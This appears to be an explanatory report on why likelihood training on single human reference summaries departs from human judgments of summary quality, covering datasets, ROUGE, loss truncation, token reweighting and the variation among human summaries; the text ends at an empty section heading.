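# Why likelihood training on single reference summaries departs from human judgments of quality, and how human feedback corrects it

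## Summaries, reference datasets and the training objective

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that conveys the main content of a longer one. Since the mid-2010s, the leading systems have been neural networks that learn from large collections of documents, each paired with a human-written summary called the reference summary, or reference. The standard method, maximum likelihood training, adjusts the network to give the references the highest probability it can. A newer method has people choose the better of two summaries and trains the network toward their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to larger models than earlier attempts had used, and argued that training a model to give human-written text a high probability does not ensure that it produces summaries people judge to be good.

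### How a model produces a summary

Extractive systems assemble a summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. The simplest one for news, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the article. Abstractive systems generate their own wording. Only they can paraphrase and generalize, but they can also make new kinds of error. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives examples of both. When summarizing a football report, a model can draw on "victorious" and "win" to produce "beat", a word the article need not contain. Another article reported that Nigeria's president-elect was confident of thwarting those who contributed to the country's instability. In the paper's tests, a basic abstractive model turned this into confidence that the new administration could destabilize Nigeria's economy. A system that only copied sentences could not have made this error, because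 the article contains no sentence with that claim.

Abstractive models build a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes the document and the summary so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,000 words in the main models of See and colleagues). A selection rule then picks one token and adds it to the summary, and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-summary marker. The rule may take the most probable token each time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Beam search instead extends several partial summaries at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

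More recent models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of web pages and books, then fine-tuned on document-summary pairs. In this report, a supervised model is a language model fine-tuned on reference summaries by maximum likelihood, with no further training on human judgments.

### The likelihood loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from its target. Call the document x and its reference y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss for this pair is

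L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The loss for a summary is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to each token the human writer used, given the document and the writer's earlier tokens. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and smaller probabilities add more.

Suppose a news report describes a storm that led a council to shut two schools on the coast, and the reference summary is "Storm closes two coastal schools". The calculation below uses made-up probabilities and one token per word, and omits the end marker.

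| Next word in the reference | Summary text the model receives | Probability of that word | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | (none yet) | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| closes | Storm | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| two | Storm closes | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| coastal | Storm closes two | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| schools | Storm closes two coastal | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Total loss** | | | **6.21** |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.002, so the model assigns this exact sentence a probability of one in 500, and −ln 0.002 is again 6.21. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the reference, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. If adjusting the model's parameters raises the probability of "two" from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss drops by 0.69. Training makes a great many small adjustments like this across the whole dataset. See and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of words, which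 would give 1.24 here.

The second column of the table always holds the human writer's words. Suppose the model's most probable first word was "Flooding", at 0.40. The next prediction in training would still follow "Storm", so training ignores how a summary beginning with "Flooding" might continue. After training there is no reference, and each prediction follows the words the model has already generated.

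### Where the references come from

This kind of training needs hundreds of thousands of reference summaries, and nobody had commissioned that many. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared evaluations, had supplied news stories with several human summaries each. But *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) points out that the 2003 and 2004 DUC collections held only 624 and 500 document-summary pairs, too few to train a large network. Researchers instead turned to websites that already paired longer texts with something resembling a summary.

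CNN/DM, the first of the three datasets, was originally built for reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, together with the bullet-point highlights that both sites print with their stories. They made questions by blanking out one name in a bullet for the model to find in the article. Nallapati and colleagues restored the names, joined each story's bullets in their original order and treated the result as a multi-sentence summary, although the bullets were not written as continuous prose. Stiennon and colleagues observed that many bullets were also written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset does not include.

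*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed so that copying from the article would fail. It takes BBC articles, removes the introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author, and uses that sentence as the reference for the remaining text. About 36% of the distinct words in these references do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and for the Daily Mail. One reference says that a man and a child were killed when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The paired document begins "Authorities said the incident took place", which refers back to the removed sentence. The journalist wrote that sentence to open the story and could assume in the rest of it that readers had already seen the opening.

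Reddit users put the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") on short versions of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues started from an existing collection of about three million posts. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short summaries were usually poor. Just over half of the remaining posts come from a single forum about relationships. The people posting know their subject better than any hired summarizer could, but they are writing to people whose advice they want, and the summary is often the last line of a hurried post.

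| Dataset | Document | Reference | Typical reference length | Pairs | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | News article, about 770 words | Website highlights, joined | 53 words, 3 to 4 sentences | About 312,000 | Nallapati and colleagues |
| XSum | BBC article without its opening, about 430 words | The opening sentence | 23 words | About 227,000 | Narayan and colleagues |
| TL;DR (filtered) | Reddit post, up to 512 tokens | The poster's own short version | 24 to 48 tokens | About 123,000 | Stiennon and colleagues |

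Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, use the phrase "incidental supervision" for the two news datasets. It also fits the third, because none of the writers was trying to set a standard for summarization systems. Each document normally has just one reference, although another competent writer might have chosen different facts or words. The data therefore don't determine which of the many acceptable summaries a system should produce.

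### What raters judge

Researchers who ask people about summaries usually split quality into parts. Three recur throughout this report.

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything it says. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as supported. Other studies call this property consistency or accuracy. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic unsupported content, which misrepresents something in the source, from extrinsic content, which adds something the source doesn't contain. In one of its examples, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One model's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic error. Another named the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because "Nigel"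 appears nowhere in the article. Extrinsic content can also be true. The reference summary for this article correctly gives the year of the election as 2016, but the article never mentions the year.

Coherence is how well the summary reads and fits together on its own. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) define a coherent summary as one that builds from sentence to sentence rather than just listing related facts. They score the grammar of individual sentences separately, as fluency. Coverage is how much of the source's important information the summary includes. Their nearest equivalent, relevance, also penalizes repetition and padding, so a long summary that includes everything can score higher on coverage than on relevance.

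Raters record these judgments in several ways. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers score every summary from 1 to 5. Stiennon and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 and described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 should mean. A summary with even one small unsupported statement could score no more than 5 for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked for a yes or no on faithfulness, so a system average of 0.84 means that 84% of the judgments were "yes".

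A comparison requires less of the rater, who sees two summaries of the same document and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities, and then rate their confidence in their choice on a nine-point scale. To make a single choice, the rater has to weigh all the qualities of the summaries together. In one hard case, a bride-to-be had written about her dread of shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary gave the gist but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed; the other was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

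Raters often disagree when they apply these definitions. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement of 0.49 among their crowd workers and 0.41 among their experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts reached 0.71 after a second round, but they could see one another's scores and discuss disputed cases, so some of the gain may come from experts moving their scores toward their colleagues'. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a paper on evaluating summaries in many languages, reports agreement near zero when annotators scored all four *SummEval* qualities, and its main evaluation kept only coherence and consistency. A rating on one dimension is therefore more trustworthy when the raters had training and a clear rubric.

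### ROUGE

Human judgments are slow and expensive. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), put the cost of even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC at more than 3,000 hours of work, and offered a family of automatic scores in its place. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with one or more references. For sequences of N words the basic formula is

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all N-word sequences in the reference)

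Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three of its four words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 3/4. Of the reference's three word pairs ("police killed", "killed the", "the gunman"), it shares only the last, so its ROUGE-2 score is 1/3. The candidate "the gunman kill police" reverses the killer and the victim but gets the same scores, because it shares the same three words and the same pair with the reference. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, gives the first candidate 3/4 and the second 2/4. A fair paraphrase such as "officers shot the attacker" scores lower than both, with 1/4 on ROUGE-1 for the word "the" and zero on ROUGE-2.

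The basic formula favours long summaries, so later papers mostly report a version called F1, which also accounts for how much of the summary's wording appears in the reference. A summary can still score well when its meaning is wrong. The one that changed Goldsmith's name also described him as the leader of another party, UKIP, and stated that he had been elected mayor. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the reference, while the same system averaged about 30 over the 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues sampled.

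Lin allowed for several references per document and scored a candidate against the one it matched best, because a document may have more than one good summary. CNN/DM, XSum and TL;DR seldom provide more than one reference, so a single reference per document usually serves as both the training target and the standard for evaluation.

A model that reproduced every reference word for word would score perfectly on both measures. But when Fabbri et al., Stiennon et al. and Zhang et al. showed readers these references alongside other summaries, the readers often preferred the others.

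## What maximum likelihood rewards and what it ignores

Maximum likelihood training makes a model imitate the people who wrote the references, including the careless ones. The loss has no term for readers' judgments of quality, so it can keep falling while readers still prefer other summaries to the model's.

### Likelihood as imitation

Suppose a large number of people each summarize document x. Let h(y | x) be the share of them who would write summary y, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. Each training example costs the model −log p(y | x) for whichever summary the dataset happens to contain. Averaged over all the writers, the cost is

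average loss = − Σ h(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible summary. Adding and subtracting Σ h log h splits this into two parts:

average loss = − Σ h(y | x) log h(y | x) + Σ h(y | x) log [h(y | x) / p(y | x)]

The first part is the entropy of the human summaries, which measures how much writers vary. Training cannot change it because it does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model, which is zero when the model gives every summary the same probability that people do, and positive otherwise. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing this divergence, called the forward KL because it averages over what people write. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this equivalence as relatively well known, and shows that a common form of reinforcement learning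 minimizes the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs.

With unlimited data and a large enough network, p would equal h. Sampling a summary from the model would then be like picking one of the writers at random and using their summary. If one writer in ten invents a detail and one in a thousand is superb, then one in ten of the model's summaries will contain an invented detail and one in a thousand will be superb. Raters comparing a sampled summary with the dataset's reference would prefer each one half the time, because both come from the same distribution.

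### One reference per document

A model can learn how writers vary even when each document has only one reference, because it also trains on similar documents. A news dataset, for example, contains many reports of storms closing schools, by many writers. Regression works the same way. Someone who predicts weight from height rarely has data on two people of exactly the same height, but the fitted line still estimates the average weight at each height because it draws on people of similar height. The gap between likelihood training and human judgments therefore need not come from having only one reference per document.

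Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, make this point about translation. A dataset of millions of sentence pairs probably includes similar sentences translated in different ways, but a small dataset has few such examples. They improved translation for systems with little training data by also training on paraphrases of the reference.

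Where data are more plentiful, extra references seem to matter less. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) compared training on one reference with training on several, for image captions and for peer reviews of machine learning papers, using the same base model within each task. People ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. For captions, the average rank was 2.68 after training on one human caption per image and 2.64 after training on all five. For reviews, it was 2.81 with one reference and 2.98 with all of them. Another version, trained on a single text that merged the points of all the references, ranked much better, at 1.87 for captions and 1.70 for reviews. The review rankings measured coverage, which favours a model trained on longer, merged texts, but the caption rankings measured overall quality. Neither task is summarization, but the results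 fit the derivation, in which more references give a better estimate of how people write and a different target changes what the model learns to write.

### The loss must cover bad references

Suppose that 10% of the references for some kind of document are bad, perhaps because they contain claims the document does not support. Sort all possible summaries into good and bad, and suppose that within each group the model matches the human writers perfectly. Only the total probability b that it gives to bad summaries is left to vary. Apart from a constant, its average loss is

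−0.9 ln(1 − b) − 0.1 ln b

| Share of bad summaries the model writes (b) | Average loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.47 |
| One in a million | 1.38 |

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The model that copies the writers' 10% failure rate has the lowest loss. The model that almost never writes a bad summary has the highest, twice that of a model that writes bad summaries half the time. Because the loss is logarithmic, it grows without limit as the probability of a reference approaches zero. To keep its loss low, a model must therefore give some probability to everything people write.

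Because real networks cannot match the human distribution exactly, training them to cover all of it can make the good summaries worse too. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to two clusters of data, a main cluster of valid points around zero and a cluster of invalid points well to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss is centred between the clusters, where there are hardly any data. Its most probable value is therefore a poor output, and no method of choosing among its outputs afterwards can repair the fit.

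Kang and Hashimoto also looked for bad references in Gigaword, a collection of news articles with their headlines. One article begins by reporting that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new system for personal computers, and its headline adds that the upgrade becomes available on Thursday. A model that learns to assign high probability to "Thursday" here will put days of the week into other headlines where the article doesn't support them. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the article text. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, so a model can lower its loss considerably by learning to invent such facts.

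### Serious and trivial errors cost the same

The loss at each step depends only on the probability the model gives the reference word, not on how it distributes the rest. Consider again the article about Zac Goldsmith, whose likely Labour opponent was Sadiq Khan. Suppose the reference reads "Conservative members backed Goldsmith, and Goldsmith will be the party's candidate", and two models each give the second "Goldsmith" a probability of 0.5. The first model puts the remaining 0.5 on "he", which is just as correct and reads better. The second puts it on "Khan", which would make the summary false. Both models have the same loss on this word, −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

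The training update also treats the two alternatives alike. A network computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. If the reference word has probability p, a training step raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. The step therefore lowers the score of "he" in the first model as much as it lowers the score of "Khan" in the second. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *ProFit* that such training penalizes valid paraphrases as if they were mistakes.

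Over many documents the loss does separate these models, because some writers use "he" in such sentences and very few name the wrong politician. But it separates them only by how often writers use each word. If writers use a wrong name and a slightly unusual synonym equally rarely, the loss penalizes both equally, though a reader would barely notice the synonym. Stiennon and colleagues list this failure to distinguish important errors from unimportant ones among the causes of the gap between likelihood and quality, along with the pressure on models to assign probability to low-quality references.

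### Dropping the references with the highest loss

In 2020 two research groups tried to fix these problems by changing the loss. Both kept the references and collected no human judgments for training.

Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, relies on the tendency of bad headlines in Gigaword to have high losses. Training begins with the ordinary loss on all the data, because early losses carry little information and the model can learn grammar even from bad headlines. The program then tracks the losses of the last 10,000 examples, estimates the cutoff above which a chosen fraction c of them lies, and sets any loss above the cutoff to zero. For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, well above the 35% of headlines that added facts, so the method also discarded many sound headlines.

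The theoretical case for truncation rests on total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's summaries from human ones. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it never errs. Consider a model that reproduces 90% of what people write and never produces the other 10%. Its total variation distance is only 0.1, but its KL divergence is infinite. Kang and Hashimoto proved that, for any fraction c of the data removed,

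(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ × (KL divergence from the remaining data to the model) + 2c + c²

For the model that omits 10%, the KL term is zero and the bound on the distance is √0.21, about 0.46. That is far above the true distance of 0.1, but the ordinary loss gives no usable bound.

When both models sampled freely, a quality score based on human judgments rose from 0.58 to 0.70, and a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Beam search on the ordinary model scored higher on quality, at 0.86. To beat it, Kang and Hashimoto added a selection step that generated many headlines and picked at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. This raised quality to 0.92 but greatly reduced diversity.

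They also asked crowd workers to rate how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. Truncation with selection averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines, 3.51 for beam search and 2.96 for free sampling from the ordinary model. A model trained on flawed headlines therefore matched or beat the human headlines on accuracy. It is unclear how much of this came from truncation, because the comparison did not include the ordinary model with the same selection step.

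Loss truncation transferred poorly to the standard summarization datasets. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, counted the outputs that contained a name, date or number missing from the source. Truncation reduced their share only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum and from 68.1% to 58.8% on CNN/DM, compared with a drop from 69.3% to 42.7% on a set of medical abstracts. It worked better there because flawed references had clearly higher losses than sound ones, averaging 0.651 against 0.437 after one pass through the data. On XSum the averages were 0.049 and 0.043, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Deleting every sentence in the CNN/DM references that had a name or number unsupported by the article lowered the share to 32.0%, but the same cleaning lowered it only to 70.0% on XSum.

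### Weighting words by the model's own probability

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) describes the mismatch in terms of recall and precision. Maximum likelihood training rewards the model for assigning high probability, on average, to human summaries. This encourages recall, since the model must cover everything people write. Readers see only what the model produces and want every output to be good, which is precision. Pang and He approximated an output's quality by the probability that a person would have written it. This choice is debatable, since people also write bad summaries, but it let them define a training method that needs only the references.

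Their method, GOLD, starts from a trained supervised model and multiplies the update for each reference word by the probability the model currently gives that word. It also multiplies the update by a reward calculated from the supervised model's probabilities for that word and the next few. The table below applies the probability weighting, without the reward, to the made-up probabilities for "Storm closes two coastal schools". The last two columns show how strongly a training step raises each word's score.

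| Reference word | Probability p | Ordinary loss, 1 − p | Weighted loss, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| closes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| two | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| coastal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| schools | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on "two", the word to which the model gave the lowest probability. With the weighting, "two" gets the weakest push and "closes" the strongest. This protects the model if "two" was the writer's error, but slows its learning if "two" was a fact from the article that it had not yet learned to pick out.

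Pang and He trained BART, a pretrained model, both ways and had crowd workers compare 200 pairs of outputs for each dataset, with three workers per pair. On CNN/DM the workers preferred GOLD's summary in 37.5% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 24.5%, and called 38.0% ties. On XSum the figures were 35.0%, 21.5% and 43.5%. Without the ties, GOLD won about 60% of the time on both. However, the workers saw the reference but not the article, and were asked to pick the summary closer to the reference in meaning. The result therefore shows that GOLD's summaries agreed better with the references, but not whether they were more faithful to the articles.

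Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose on CNN/DM from 5.41 to 9.60 (lower is better), while ROUGE-2 improved from 21.28 to 22.09. After the change, the model was worse at predicting the references as a whole but better at producing a summary that resembled one.

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a similar weighting to fine-tune general language models. They multiplied each token's loss by its probability and dropped the reward, which required changing one line of code. One small model specialized in mathematics averaged 15.9% accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the weighted loss. *ProFit* goes further by ignoring every reference token whose probability is below a threshold. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the weighting on a model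 with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The benefit depends on how well the model's earlier training covered the subject. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary loss with one that pushes in proportion to p(1 − p), as in the last column of the table. In mathematics, which was common in the base models' training data, the weighted loss raised one model's average accuracy from 22.7% to 36.5%. On medical questions the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters, which were rare in the training data, the ordinary loss reached 35.2% exact answers with the best model and the weighted loss reached zero. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. The ordinary loss has a target probability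 of 1 for the reference word, while the weighted loss has a target of 2p − p². For a word at 0.80 the target is 0.96, but for a word at 0.01 it is about 0.02, so training leaves the model's original prediction mostly unchanged.

None of these later studies tested summaries, and there is reason to doubt that their results carry over. *ProFit* assumes that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable phrasing, but in summaries they are often names, dates and numbers. Flores and Cohan found that in flawed CNN/DM references, after one pass of training, ordinary words had an average loss of 0.13, while names and numbers that the article supported averaged 1.45. On XSum, supported names and numbers had a higher loss than unsupported ones, 1.35 against 0.95. Weighting tokens by probability would therefore weaken the training signal for many of the facts a summary most needs to get right.

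All of these methods share another limit. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the push toward a reference word but can never reverse it. If a writer invented "Thursday", truncation or weighting can remove the push toward that word, but neither can push the model away from it.

### Probable summaries and good summaries

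A reasonable objection to much of this argument is that practical systems seldom sample at random. They usually take the most probable word at each step or use beam search, so the bad summaries that the model had to cover may rarely appear. If nine writers in ten are accurate and the tenth makes a different mistake each time, following the majority should give better results than the average writer does. Factuality scores for Gigaword support this, since the same model scored 3.51 with beam search and 2.96 with free sampling.

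But probability measures how common a summary is, and faults can be common. If most headlines of a certain type include a day that the article doesn't mention, the most probable headline will include one too. A wording's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose 60% of writers mention that the storm closed two schools, in twenty different wordings used by 3% each, and the other 40% all write "Storm closes schools". The vague version is by far the most probable single summary, although most writers gave the number.

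*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) generalizes the point. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads, and any one such sequence is much less probable. The paper proposes that human-like text is typical in the same way, with a log probability close to the model's average, and finds that most high-quality text fits this description. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports a compatible pattern, in which crowd workers' ratings of responses rose with probability over most of the range and fell at the top, where the text became repetitive or nonsensical. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), the correlation between human ratings of 300 texts and their estimated machine probability was 0.097, too small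 to distinguish from chance. Beam search output had the lowest average rating there, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text. These last two studies looked at more open-ended writing, where searching for probable text does more harm than it does in summarization.

The most direct test on summaries comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose models all chose the most probable token at every step in the final evaluation because this worked better than the sampling methods they tried. Raters still preferred the supervised model's summaries to the TL;DR references only 43% of the time. They preferred those of a feedback-trained model a tenth of its size, choosing tokens the same way, 61% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the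 supervised and feedback-trained models.

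## How much human summaries of the same text differ

Researchers who collected several summaries of the same material found that the writers differed widely, both in the facts they chose and in their wording. This variation matters because most datasets supply only one reference per document.

### Different facts and different words

For the 2001 round of DUC, a series of shared summarization evaluations, ten retired information analysts assembled sets of about ten documents each. Three people then independently summarized each test set at several lengths. Harman and Over (2004), in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, compared two of the three summaries for 20 of these sets. They call a human-written reference summary a "model", as does much of the DUC literature.

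Overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both summaries divided by the number that appear in either. For 50-word summaries, the average was 0.151. If each summary has 40 distinct words, the two share only about ten, and these include words such as "the" and "of". Only 6 of the 20 pairs had any three-word sequence in common. For 200-word summaries, the average overlap was only 0.197.

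The pair with the most overlap was about the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Both writers placed the spill in Prince William Sound, gave its size and described the cleanup. One gave the size as 8.4 million gallons and mentioned an indictment on five criminal charges. The other gave it as 11.3 million and reported a cost of almost $2 billion, 117 miles of oily beach and a drop in Exxon's earnings.

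The two summaries with the least overlap were about crashes of US military aircraft. One writer said in general terms that such crashes are more common than people suspect, that the press covers only the serious ones at length, and that an investigation always follows. The other listed the losses by year and aircraft type, beginning with four F-16s and two F-14s in 1988. Both are defensible ways to summarize ten articles in 50 words, but a summary that followed one would look poor when compared with the other.

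A set of ten documents gives a writer more to choose from than a single article does, so summaries of a single article are a useful check. For *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, Van Halteren and Teufel (2003) collected 50 summaries, each of about 100 words, of one BBC report on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Ten of the writers were researchers with native or near-native English, and the other 40 were Dutch students. Van Halteren and Teufel broke every summary into small facts. For example, "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male.

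Each summary contained 32 to 55 facts, and the whole collection contained 256. The table shows how many of the 256 the writers agreed on.

| Share of writers who included the fact | Number of such facts | Length of a summary stating them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 words ("Fortuyn was murdered") |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 words |
| At least 75% | 11 | 20 words |
| At least 50% | 19 | 47 words |
| At least 30% | 45 | 104 words |

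Van Halteren and Teufel found 256 different facts in their collection of summaries of the same article, and new ones were still appearing as they added the last summaries. A summary built from the most popular facts would have to include 26 that most of the writers left out to reach the requested length. Some of this variety was error, since 87 of the facts had no basis in the article, including the false claim that the police caught the suspect at the scene.

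### Scoring content by how many writers chose it

In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) turned this partial agreement into a way of scoring summaries. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and mark the passages that express the same meaning, whatever the wording. Each shared or unique meaning is a content unit, weighted by the number of writers who expressed it. In one example, six people summarized an industrial espionage case involving General Motors and Volkswagen. All six reported that an executive named Lopez left GM for VW, so that unit has weight 6. Three dated the move to March 1993, so that unit has weight 3. The method gets its name because the units usually form a pyramid, with a few at the top that every writer mentioned and many at the bottom that only one did.

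To score a new summary, annotators find its content units in the pyramid and add up their weights. A unit that no reference contains has weight zero. Then

pyramid score = (total weight of the summary's units) ÷ (highest total possible with that number of units)

Suppose four people summarize a longer report on the storm that closed two coastal schools, and include these facts:

| Content unit | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Weight |
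|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm hit the coast | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| Two schools closed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| Ferries stopped running | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Some homes lost power | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 3 |
| The schools reopen on Monday | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| A fallen tree blocked a road | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| The mayor thanked the crews | ✓ | | | | 1 |

Summary A mentions the storm, the closures, the ferries and the power cuts. Its weights are 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, the highest total that four units can reach, so it scores 1. Summary B mentions the storm, the closures, the reopening and the tree. Half of its content differs from Summary A's, but its weights also total 14, so it gets the same score. Summary C mentions the storm, the closures, the ferries and the mayor's thanks. Its weights total 12, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86.

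With only one reference, every unit in it has weight 1, and the scores depend on who wrote it. Against writer 2, A scores 4/4 and B scores 3/4. Against writer 3, the two scores are reversed. Against writer 1, C scores 4/4 and beats B, because a single reference can't show that the other three writers left out the mayor's thanks.

Real summaries behave the same way. Nenkova and colleagues gathered ten human summaries for each of three document sets, and found that a single summary's score could range from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on which other summary served as the only reference. They then compared pairs of summaries using a small pyramid and again using nine references, counting any score difference below 0.06 as a tie. The results differed 35% of the time when the small pyramid used one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. They recommend four or five references as a reasonable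 balance between stable scores and the effort of collecting references.

Teufel and van Halteren (2004), in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, put the number of human summaries needed at 20 to 30 for a nearly fixed ranking of all the summaries of a text, including those that Nenkova and colleagues would call ties. When they ranked summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait against one human summary and then against another, the two rankings correlated at 0.48 on average. For the Fortuyn article, the average was 0.20.

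### What this does to ROUGE

ROUGE does not account for differences in wording the way a person matching content units by hand can. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the choice of reference affects ROUGE scores, using three collections with several human summaries per document. SummEval has 100 news articles from CNN/DM, each with the original website highlights and ten summaries by crowd workers. GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, with five summaries each. DUC2004 has 489 news stories, most with four summaries of up to 75 characters.

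When each human summary was scored against the other human summaries of the same document, the average ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 28.5 for SummEval, 27.5 for GUMSum and 24.9 for DUC2004. Scores also varied widely within a document. On SummEval, the best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, with each summary scored against its closest-matching reference. The outputs of all the summarization systems for an article typically spanned less than 20 points. This comparison is rough because the human summaries and system outputs were scored against different sets of references.

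Next they tested whether the choice of reference changes which system appears better. They picked one human summary per document at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times. On *SummEval*, with 20 systems, the average rank correlation between two such rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). This means about a quarter of system pairs switch order when the references change. ROUGE needed five to ten references per document to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so paraphrasing lowers a summary's score less than it does under ROUGE.

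Casola and colleagues also had three master's students in computational linguistics rate the GUMSum summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones people had written. The students then picked the best of the nine summaries of each document. Newer models have since replaced the four language models in the study.

| Source of the summary | Coherence | Consistency (faithfulness) | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best |
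|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% |
| Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% |
| People (average of five writers) | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% |

If picks were random, each summary would get 11% of them. Claude's summaries equalled or beat the human ones on every quality, though the margins were small compared with the spread of the ratings. Raters gave the human summaries between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5, even though those summaries scored only 27.5 on ROUGE-L against one another, so a low ROUGE score against another person's summary is weak evidence that a summary is bad.

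### What averaging removes

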